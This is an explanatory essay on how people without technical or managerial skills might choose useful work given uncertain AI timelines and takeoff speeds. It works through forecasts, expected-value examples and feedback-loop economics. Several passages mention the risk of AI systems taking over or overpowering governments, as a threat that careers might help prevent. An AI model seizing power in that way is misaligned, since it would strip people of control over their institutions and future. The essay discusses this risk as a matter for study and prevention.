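# Choosing useful work before an AI takeoff, for people without technical or managerial skills

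## What does the question ask, and of whom?

An AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long one would last, or whether it will begin in two years, in thirty or never. Some people think it likely enough within their working lives to plan around, and they want their work to help it go well. Most career advice on how to do that is written for programmers, researchers and people who can run an organisation. This leaves out many people, and the question is what one of them should do without knowing whether or when a takeoff will come.

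### Takeoff, its date and its speed

*Transformative AI* is the usual term for what these people expect. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings on a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was explaining the plans of the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later reported that most newcomers misunderstood the definition. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the economy and society, while *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by its abilities. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), an essay for general readers, uses AGI for systems that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Such a system would not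 be transformative if it were never released from the laboratory.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when transformative AI arrives. A single year makes a poor timeline. A better one is a spread, for instance 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 80 percent by 2070. (Those numbers are only an illustration; serious forecasts run from a couple of years to several decades.)

*Takeoff speed* is how long the takeoff lasts once it has begun, from months (fast) to decades (slow). The usual proposed cause of a fast takeoff is *automated AI research*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Codex, a coding model from OpenAI. If Codex does 1 percent of the work of creating the next AI, that AI arrives a little sooner. A more advanced system does 5 percent of the work, a later one does 50 percent, and an AGI does all of it,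 faster than people and in millions of copies. The takeoff could last months if each step greatly shortens the next, or decades if slow experiments or shortages of chips or electricity hold it back.

There is no agreed way to measure the speed of a takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains, measures the time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and stops at 100 percent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead. In his definition, which appears in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Any other takeoff is fast. Doubling in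 four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent today, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be unprecedented in economic history. The choice of definition also affects how long a takeoff appears to last. If AI took ten years to get from 20 to 100 percent of tasks and then six months to reach superintelligence, the takeoff would last ten years by Davidson's definition and six months by Bostrom's.

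People often hear "slow takeoff" as "a long time from now". The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* comes from somebody who made that mistake for years, and who blames it partly on Christiano, who popularised the term and happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and a late one. (Christiano no longer sounds like a man with long timelines. In lectures that 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises, he expects much faster gains in 2027 and 2028.)

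Two invented histories show that date and speed are separate.

In the *late and fast* scenario, AI improves slowly enough for people to adapt for eighteen years. Offices change, some jobs disappear and others appear. In January 2044 a company finishes a system that can do all the work of its research staff, and by Christmas machines are far better than any human at every kind of thinking.

In the *early and slow* scenario, AI systems match a competent person at most desk work in 2029. Change is slow after that because chips run short, experiments can't be rushed, parliaments forbid some uses, and hospitals need a decade to change their procedures. The machines still keep improving, and by 2044 they are far beyond any human.

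Both histories reach superintelligence in 2044. In the late, fast case, a person gets eighteen more or less ordinary years and then a few months of upheaval. In the early, slow case, they get three ordinary years and then spend fifteen working inside the takeoff. Someone who knew only the arrival date would therefore know almost nothing about how to spend the time before it.

### The person and three examples

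The question concerns people who do not write code and have no training in mathematics, machine learning or computer security. They also have not run a team, a budget, an event or an office, or shown much talent for it. The lack of managerial skill is the bigger problem, because advisers who write for "non-technical" people often recommend operations, programme management and leadership.

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a British charity that advises people on careers that do good. When an interviewer for 80,000 Hours asked him in 2026 about people who didn't think AI jobs suited them, he said that many organisations reported a shortage in operations, by which he meant management, HR, accounting, finding offices and hiring. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* points good writers towards communicating ideas, people who can handle bureaucracy towards AI governance or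 electoral politics, and people who are good at managing other people, events or organisations towards operations management or *field-building*, which means finding, informing and training others who then work on AI risk. The last of those suggestions mostly doesn't suit people without managerial skills. The word *generalist* can also mislead them, because in AI safety hiring it means somebody who does organisational work other than research, and many of those jobs require managerial skill.

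This can be overstated. Accounting is not management, and many people learn it. Todd also thinks newcomers can get into operations, communications or policy roles within a couple of months, though this needs checking against the evidence on whether employers hire them. People can also be useful without a paid job. A commenter on *The Bar for Contributing to AI Safety is Lower than You Think* objected that the post had conflated the low bar for contributing with the high bar for being hired. *Work on AI risk* strictly means paid work meant to make the arrival of transformative AI go well, including policy, communications and support roles. The person may end up doing something useful that falls outside this definition.

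Three people show how much the answer can vary.

The student is 20 and has to choose a course of study. They have almost no money and a lot of time. They cannot code now but might be able to in two years.

The care worker is 35 and looks after old people in a residential home. The job takes patience, physical skill and the ability to win frightened people's trust, and the wages leave little to save or give away.

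The copywriter is 50, writes advertisements and product pages, and has savings. AI systems already produce much of this kind of writing. The copywriter could retrain, but would have perhaps fifteen years to benefit from it.

If the takeoff starts early and moves slowly, the three people are 23, 38 and 53 when it begins, and it lasts through the middle of the care worker's career. If it starts late and moves fast, they are 38, 53 and 68, and the copywriter has probably retired.

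### What makes one job more useful than another

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a food bank has more volunteers than shifts, and Maria packs forty boxes on a Saturday morning. If she had stayed home, the next person on the list would have packed thirty-five, so her counterfactual impact is five boxes. A full count would also include whatever the other volunteer did with the free morning. The same calculation applies to any job with many good applicants.

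A person's *comparative advantage* is the work for which they give up least, relative to others who could do it. Say two flatmates share the cooking and the cleaning. Ana cooks dinner in 30 minutes and cleans the kitchen in 40. Ben needs 90 minutes to cook and 50 to clean, so he is slower at both. If Ana cooks and Ben cleans, the chores take 80 minutes in total. If they swap, the chores take 130, so Ben should clean. Similarly, someone who is worse than the available experts at every task still has a comparative advantage in something, though that doesn't guarantee that anybody will pay for it.

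*Career capital* is the stock of skills, contacts, credentials and savings that makes later work more useful. A kitchen porter builds it when he spends a winter learning to cook, gets to know a chef who will vouch for him and saves three months' rent, even if he washes no more plates than before. Career capital takes time to build and use, so the date of takeoff matters a lot to the student.

The timing of the work also matters. *Leverage* is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome in a particular scenario. For example, an hour of stacking sandbags does more before the river rises than after.

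This applies to money as well as labour. *Direct work* means helping a cause through one's own labour. *Earning to give* means choosing a job for its pay and donating a substantial part of that pay to fund other people's work. Earning to give depends on having a wage high enough to make donating worthwhile, though it can seem the obvious option for someone with few of the skills that AI safety organisations want.

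### How people have asked it

Someone asked the question most bluntly on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, in a thread titled *What can people not smart/technical/"competent" enough for AI research/AI risk work do*. The asker adds that this describes most people, then mostly answers their own question.

The asker's main idea is to look after the researchers. Somebody could cook them the healthiest possible food, track their biometrics as coaches do with athletes, or keep them company when they feel low. The asker wonders what an hour of reduced discomfort, or ten more productive years, would be worth to an important researcher like Chris Olah. The other main idea is to mentor gifted young people and spare them some of the burden of school. The model is Danielle Strachman, who managed the Thiel Fellowship, a programme for precocious founders, and by the asker's account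 didn't need to be a genius to do it. The asker also writes a good deal about microplastics and anti-ageing drugs.

A helper who raised a brilliant researcher's output by 5 percent would add the equivalent of a twentieth of that researcher's work, which may be more than the helper could do alone. But a well-paid researcher who wants a cook can already hire one. Nobody in the thread reports that a cook or a companion changed what any researcher produced, or cites trials to support the drug claims. Mentoring seems to me the better of the two proposals, since a bored fourteen-year-old can't hire a mentor, but it helps slowly, and on a short timeline it may not help at all.

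One person replied that good policy matters more than talented researchers. They argued that better funding, education, healthcare and housing would let more talented people contribute, so nearly anything that makes the whole system work better helps. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone choose between two jobs, because almost every honest job meets that standard. A final commenter listed operations, movement-building, communication, website work and policy. This list is close to what professional advisers now recommend. Of these options, communication and policy are the most open to someone who can neither code nor manage.

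Other writers were more encouraging. Severin (2022), in *AGI Safety Needs People With All Skillsets!*, had once believed that only people from computer science or mathematics could help, and only those cleverer than himself. He answered that researchers depend on others to set up their organisations, build their funding and run their retreats. That is true, but these are mostly tasks for organisers. Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes, listed jobs with the skills each needs, with technical ability and security expertise at the top. Venki (2025), in *Venki's Shortform*, collected the answers he had heard to what a layperson should do about AI risk. One was to found or join an AI lab that gets ahead while staying relatively safe, which suggests that some people had in mind a layperson with unusual skills or resources. *How can average people contribute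 to AI safety* opened more pessimistically, quoting the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who thinks most people are aware of AI but powerless over it.

The professional advice has become more urgent. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) argued that there was a window to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed. Its *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026) explained that 80,000 Hours had stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because it thought transformative AI had become an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The charity still advertised junior jobs in those fields, mainly because they build career capital.

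The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board answered the objection that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI by arguing that fit rarely depends on the cause, since every cause needs operations, strategy and communications. That answer works for an operations manager at a malaria charity, but much less well for the care worker, who does none of those jobs. 80,000 Hours concedes that its board leaves out the best option for some people, because it lists only jobs above a certain bar of impact.

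Todd's 2026 advice also covers people who stay in their present careers. *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* gives his top three suggestions for them: donate, spread ideas and build political will. None of these requires coding skills or management experience, but how much each achieves is a separate question.

### Helping the world and protecting oneself

A person who expects a takeoff may want it to go well for everybody, and may also want to get through it with an income and a tolerable life. Both goals are reasonable, but advisers often switch between them without saying so.

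*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously*, for example, criticizes practical advice on AI as shallow, soon out of date, or meant for a tiny elite who can get jobs at leading AI companies. Its own advice is to use AI seriously, keep hold of tasks whose results are hard to check, and avoid losing one's skills. That may well protect a career, but it would do next to nothing to help anyone control a superintelligent machine. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* likewise starts from what people should do differently in daily life, and *What lines of work are safe from AI automation* offers career advice, including work for which customers will pay extra to deal with a human being. Todd's interview covers both aims, and includes caregiving among the jobs that should hold their value because customers want a human being.

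That helps the care worker pay the rent, but it doesn't help reduce AI risk. Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI vs. most important century AI* argues that AI able to transform science and technology has a solid chance of arriving before AI that makes lower-skilled workers unemployable, because it might not need to match people at physical dexterity or social interaction. If Karnofsky is right, the care worker could stay employed throughout a takeoff that ends in catastrophe.

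Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, separates the aims better than most. He thinks personal preparation won't help much in the worst scenarios and helps most in the messy ones in between. He would do the cheap and broadly useful things first, then probably turn to preventing bad outcomes. That order seems sensible, and the aims hardly compete when the precautions are small. They do compete for savings, because if the copywriter gives ten thousand pounds to an AI safety group, that money won't be there to live on if the copywriter runs out of work.

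## How should an uncertain date change the choice?

If transformative AI were certain to arrive in 2028, the student should probably skip a four-year degree, but if it were certain to arrive in 2050, the degree would be an easy choice. Well-informed people give dates across that whole range, so the student has to choose without knowing the date.

### What forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a fast takeoff. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, revised its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Six days later, the podcaster Patel (2026) published Christiano's forecast in *Paul Christiano*. At the end of the month, Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, a co-founder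 of the research group Epoch AI, expects slower progress.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a much wider range earlier in 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The last two sources on the list are Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who posts one, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts.

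| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, speaking to Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
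| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Metaculus, list of AGI questions | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, writing for Forethought | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away |
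| Erdil, speaking to Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April to May 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

A *median* is the date by which a forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that could do nearly every desk job, and an AI system could do all the research at an AI company without meeting that standard. The panel's median date also assumes that such AI will arrive this century. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent, so the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40 percent than 50.

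Forecasts also differ when people are predicting the same event. Kokotajlo and Erdil both estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50 percent likely and Erdil about 20 percent. Patel found that both men considered this a fairly small difference, since a 20 percent chance is already alarming, but it may seem quite large to someone deciding whether to start a degree.

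BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto he saw a high risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems overpower governments, within three years. He saw a "material risk" within six to 18 months. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an interview in which he spoke of a severe risk over the next 6 to 12 months. These are one man's judgements, and he rounds the timeframes differently on different occasions.

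Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the nearest dates are outliers even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Much of the November alarm followed a report by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, on how much AI is speeding up research at the company Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the report a strong reason to expect earlier dates, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people have now overreacted. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

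Other people expect nothing so sudden. AI might stop improving for a while (a plateau), or it might keep improving while firms and governments take decades to absorb it (gradual diffusion). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous graphs measure performance on tidy test problems, and that AI does much worse on real work. He compares the graphs with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence about the next twenty years, but it bears directly on automated AI research, which the 2027 dates depend on.

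People who predict earlier dates have better recent track records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18 months. This is a reason to distrust a median of 2050, but a weaker reason to believe in 2027, because somebody can be right about 18 months of progress and wrong about a sudden acceleration.

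The forecasts also change faster than a career can. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated programmer had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 percent chance of an automated AI researcher before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027. His colleague Eli Lifland moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single revision. Early in the year Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expects it by 2030. Dates can also move later, as Kokotajlo's did before they moved earlier. A student who enrolled in September and changed plans at each revision would have left the course by mid-November.

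Ord advises having broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume that most of them are wrong, and many of those people have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo's forecast when Ord wrote is an example of a wide range. His most likely year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, yet he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and replying that Kokotajlo evidently has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a fairer summary than "four years".

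Kokotajlo's range has presumably narrowed since, but the advice still holds for someone who can't judge the evidence personally. The earliest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies do slow it, takeoff will come later than those forecasts predict, so a person planning a career should give later dates more weight to account for that chance.

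### How to choose without a date

A few scenarios are enough to plan with. In his interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd uses AGI by 2029, a plateau that lasts for decades, and a timeline between the two. He argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

A person can then compare two plans with a simple calculation. For each scenario, multiply four numbers:

probability × useful years left × output per year × leverage

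The plan's expected value is the sum over all the scenarios. *Useful years* end when AI can do the person's work better or when people can no longer change the outcome, whichever happens first.

Here is an example. All of its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a person has 2, 10 or 25 useful years left, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and suppose for now that leverage is 1 everywhere. If they start work now, they lose three months to getting started and then produce 1 unit of useful work a year. Their expected output is

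0.3 × 1.75 + 0.4 × 9.75 + 0.3 × 24.75 = 11.85 units.

If they train for four years first, they then produce 2 units a year. They achieve nothing in the two-year scenario, because it ends before the training does. In the others they work for 6 and 21 years, so the sum is

0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.3 × 42 = 17.4 units.

Training comes out ahead despite a 30 percent chance that it is completely wasted. Starting now yields only 0.525 units in the two-year scenario and 11.325 in the other two. For starting now to match training, work in the two-year scenario would need about 11.6 times the leverage of work in the others, since 0.525 × 11.6 + 11.325 is roughly 17.4, the total for training.

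That threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 3 if the person raises the probability of the two-year scenario to 60 percent, with 25 percent for ten years and 15 percent for twenty-five. It also depends on counting every year equally. Most work done decades before a takeoff may make no difference, and only the last two years of each scenario may count, because that is when companies and governments make lasting decisions. In that case, training yields 2.8 units, starting now yields 1.9, and the threshold is about 2.7.

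The person also has options besides starting now or training for four years. They could work for two years and then train if no takeoff has happened. Or they could take a one-year course that raises their output to 1.5 units a year.

| Plan | 2 useful years | 10 useful years | 25 useful years | Expected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 1.75 | 9.75 | 24.75 | 11.85 |
| Train for four years | 0 | 12 | 42 | 17.4 |
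| Work for two years, then train for four | 1.75 | 9.75 | 39.75 | 16.35 |
| Train for one year | 1.5 | 13.5 | 36 | 16.65 |

Both extra plans do nearly as well as the four-year training, and both achieve something in the two-year scenario. Working first and training later beats training immediately if early work has more than 3 times the leverage. The one-year course beats the four-year one above about 2.7 times. This assumes that the short course offers half the benefit in a quarter of the time, which real courses may not. Still, someone torn between a long degree and no training should look for a short course before worrying about when AI will arrive.

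### Does early work count for more?

Many people concerned about AI think that uncertainty about the date favours preparing for an early takeoff. If transformative AI arrives in two years, few people will have worked on making it go well, so each of them matters more. The danger is probably greater too, because a sudden takeoff gives governments less time to react. Campaigners and researchers also have better access to today's leading AI companies than they may have in 2040, when a government project or a Chinese company could be in the lead. Finally, preparing for an early takeoff leaves time to prepare for a later one if the early one doesn't happen, but somebody who prepares only for 2045 won't be ready to help in 2028.

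Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor accept much of this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), but argue that it leaves something out. They compare scenarios in which AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates leave more time to recruit people, raise money and work out what to do. The date also affects how much good it does to prevent an AI takeover, which is the more original part of their argument. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a small clique would seize power instead, or if a war would ruin the future anyway, just as saving a house from a fire is worth less if somebody is going to demolish it next year.

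MacAskill and Taylor therefore separate two ways of helping:

- The value of reducing takeover risk is the reduction in that risk, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- The value of improving the future in other ways (by preventing coups, for instance, or by helping the public reason well) is the size of the improvement, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

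Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities for each date: that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling almost everything, that no other global catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values hold some power, and that society avoids serious mistakes in reflecting on its values and bargaining over them. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, though the four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16. MacAskill's results were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. They rate 2027 lower than 2035 mainly because a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They rate 2045 lower mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then.

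By these numbers, the future after a 2035 transition is worth about 30 to 50 percent more than the future after a 2027 one. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. That is a small increase, and MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately could probably achieve it. They advise donors to focus on dates nearer 2035, because organisations can't spend a sudden large increase in funding well. They tentatively advise people who want to improve the future in other ways to focus on dates like 2045.

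The figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily. MacAskill and Taylor call several of them "illegible guesses" and admit that the same exercise on another day could have put 2027 first. They care more about the principle that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards. The November forecasts don't undermine that principle, because the note deliberately leaves aside how likely each date is. A person who now thinks 2027 more likely would need to change only the probabilities in the calculation, not the leverage.

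Their note allows a rough estimate of how much crowding matters. Effective altruism, the movement from which much of the AI safety field comes, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Suppose the number of people working on AI risk grows at that rate and each person's contribution shrinks in proportion, which is only a guess. Work in the two-year scenario then has 2 to 6 times the leverage of work in the ten-year scenario, and work in the 25-year scenario has much less than either. With these weights in the example above, training for four years is still better than starting early if the field grows by 10 percent a year (7.8 units against 6.8), but worse if it grows by 25 percent (5.2 against 7.3). So starting early can be the better choice on plausible numbers, provided that the person can start.

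That proviso matters a lot for somebody with little career capital. Leverage multiplies output, so it adds little for a person who can produce almost nothing within two years. If the student would produce only 0.2 units a year without training, early work would need about 144 times the leverage of later work to justify skipping the degree. MacAskill and Taylor's exception for early work covers people with experience and contacts, and the student, the care worker and the copywriter have neither in this field.

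The estimate for training should be equally realistic, because a degree doubles a graduate's output only if they find work that uses it. If half of those who complete the four years never find such work and contribute nothing, expected output falls from 17.4 units to 8.7, which is less than the 11.85 from starting now. The student should therefore find out what a course's recent graduates are doing before enrolling, and that information may matter more than any forecast in the table.

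Some of the work that MacAskill and Taylor think is better suited to late dates needs no scientific training. They say reaching out to school and university students does much more good if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than if it arrives in 2027, and so does supporting candidates for junior political office, who need years to rise to more powerful posts. A person who can't yet do anything useful to prepare for AI arriving in 2027 could reasonably leave that to others and help with work like this.

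### Projects that take five years or more

Ord thinks that people who worry about AI already neglect slow projects. His examples include founding an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, completing a PhD, making a major career change and climbing the ladder in a large institution. He thinks governments and the wider public should do much more to prepare for an early arrival, but that professionals who work on AI risk already prepare heavily for one and may even be betting on it.

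His own example is whether to write another book, which would take about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He had come to think there was no time for it, but then calculated that the book would keep 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have, because he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. He admits that this is only part of the calculation, because work on AI risk probably matters more now than it will once the field is crowded. He still guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, since people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

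Whether that still holds under the newer forecasts depends on how likely you think they are. Suppose the chance of transformative AI within five years is 60 percent. The book keeps 40 percent of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would have been three times as good as the alternative (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). At 80 percent, it keeps only 20 percent, and the alternative is better (0.2 × 3 = 0.6). Someone who fully accepts the AI Futures Project's dates should therefore drop most slow projects, but someone who gives those dates even odds can keep a slow project that suits them much better than anything else.

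The projects Ord cites make this kind of work look easier than it is, because they all succeeded and their founders were unusually able. He helped to launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it grew to more than 10,000 members in 17 years. He wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and many people working on those risks have told him that it inspired them. He also cites Allan Dafoe, who helped to found the field of AI governance. A person who can't run an organisation shouldn't expect to found one, and most books don't lead readers into a new career. For the student, the realistic options on Ord's list are a degree followed by gradual promotion in the civil service or another large institution. For the care worker and the copywriter, they are a change of career or a long writing project.

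Ord's other point, that the longer AI takes, the less the world will resemble today's, may help these three more. By 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have made AI a bitter political issue. He would put less effort into plans that depend on the details of the present, and spend less time on daily news about which company is ahead. A newcomer can spend a year learning which laboratory has released what, and nearly all of it will be useless in a decade. Learning to write clearly, understand how a law passes or read a budget should stay useful much longer.

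thezvi argues that a plan should prepare for both early and late dates, though this is hard to do. He says a plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is "not a good plan", and neither is one that assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. In a separate post from the same month, he tells readers to be ready both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

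This is good advice for a movement or a government, which can put some people on each scenario. Applied strictly to one person, it goes too far, because it would rule out the four-year training, which had the highest expected output in the example. Thousands of people work on the problem, so one student can prepare for 2040 while others prepare for 2028. The student does still need a fallback, such as a degree that also leads to ordinary jobs, and some savings.

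### Career stage and the cost of waiting

Todd also argues, in his interview with Qureshi, that the right moment to aim for depends on how far along a person is in their career, so none of his three timelines suits everyone. A senior government official can influence a decision this year but may have retired by 2045, when a new graduate who has very little influence today might be an official. Todd suggests each of them weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks.

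Age changes the calculation even for people without influence. The copywriter will retire in about fifteen years however late AI arrives, so the longest scenario in the example shrinks from 25 useful years to 15. Training for four years then yields 11.4 units, and starting now yields 8.85. Training still wins, but early work would need only about 5.9 times the leverage to reverse the result, down from 11.6. The copywriter can also already write, a skill somebody might use next month. Of the three people, the copywriter has the best reason to start now and the student has the best reason to train. The care worker has thirty working years left, which favours training, but can't easily live for four years without wages. A longer evening course might be the most they can manage.

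Waiting also has a downside, which is large for anyone who expects a very early takeoff. In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, Rodriguez urges readers to change jobs quickly and reports a calculation by Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects for scenarios in which little time remains. If a person has one year left and needs three months to learn the field and find a role, nine useful months remain. A month's delay uses up one of the nine, or about 11 percent of the good they could still do.

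The arithmetic is correct, but the percentage depends on how far away takeoff is. A month's delay takes away about 5 percent of the useful time if takeoff is two years away, and less than 1 percent if it is ten years away. Across the three scenarios in the example, it takes away about 0.7 percent of the expected useful time. The percentage also depends on the assumption that finding a role takes three months. If takeoff is a year away and the care worker needs nine months to find a role, a month's delay takes away a third of the remaining useful time. If they need twelve, they would have no time in the new role, so in that scenario they would do better to find something useful that doesn't require a new job.

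A month of delay can also be worthwhile if the person spends it finding better work. With only one year left, the better work would have to be 12.5 percent more useful to make up for the lost month. Across the three scenarios, it would have to be only 0.7 percent more useful, and a few weeks of asking employers whom they actually hire could easily lead to that much improvement.

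## How does the speed of takeoff change what is useful?

How long a takeoff would last, and so how long people would have to influence it, depends mainly on whether AI systems that do AI research would keep speeding up progress or speed it up only somewhat.

### The feedback loop

AI companies improve their models by training them with more computing power, or *compute*, and by finding better methods, which produce a more capable model from the same compute. A takeoff lasting only months would have to come mostly from better methods, because a company can change its software in a day but needs years to build a chip factory.

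*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which researchers use AI to find a more efficient way to train a model, their company uses that method to train a more capable model, and the researchers use the new model to find the next improvement sooner. This loop is popularly called *recursive self-improvement*, but people use the term for anything from AI that helps researchers slightly to AI that does all the work.

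The loop can fade out even if every step works, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Cunningham and colleagues therefore derive a condition for *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that progress keeps speeding up without any more researchers or chips. In simplified notation it is

a + b × c > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which research output rises when training methods become 1 percent more efficient, not counting help from better AI. It is low when good ideas are getting harder to find. *b* is the percentage by which research output rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which AI's capability rises when methods become 1 percent more efficient. The total must exceed 1 for progress to speed up, because each further 1 percent is a bigger improvement than the last, so research output has to grow in proportion just to keep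 the rate of progress steady.

For illustration, if *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.7 and progress slows down. If research responds twice as strongly to better AI, *b* is 1.6, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

The length of a takeoff depends heavily on small differences in how long each generation of AI takes to build compared with the one before. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months. If each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, any number of generations would fit into five years. If each takes half as long, they would fit into two years. In practice, progress would hit physical limits first. But if each takes 10 percent longer, the tenth generation alone takes more than two years.

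### What could slow it down

Researchers need chips to test new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If AI gives researchers a hundred times as many ideas but they get no more chips, most of the ideas will have to wait. The AI systems doing the research need chips too. Progress could also stall for lack of good training data, or of human judgement about which ideas to test.

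AI will probably help with some parts of the work much more than others, which can produce a burst of progress that then stops. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute use by a factor of ten lowers the total from 100 units to 55, but reducing it by a factor of a hundred lowers the total only to 50.5. Overall efficiency can't quite double, because the other process still uses 50 units.

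Firms and governments may adopt AI slowly even while AI research speeds up. A hospital that takes ten years to approve an AI system delays the benefit to its patients, but an AI company can use the same system in research in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy, and the narrow ones could improve much faster. Slow adoption would still reduce the revenue that pays for chips, and governments could restrict AI research directly. But anyone who waits to act until AI has transformed their own workplace may act too late.

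### Evidence that the loop is running

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind much of the November alarm, is about whether this loop is running inside Anthropic. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions, arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

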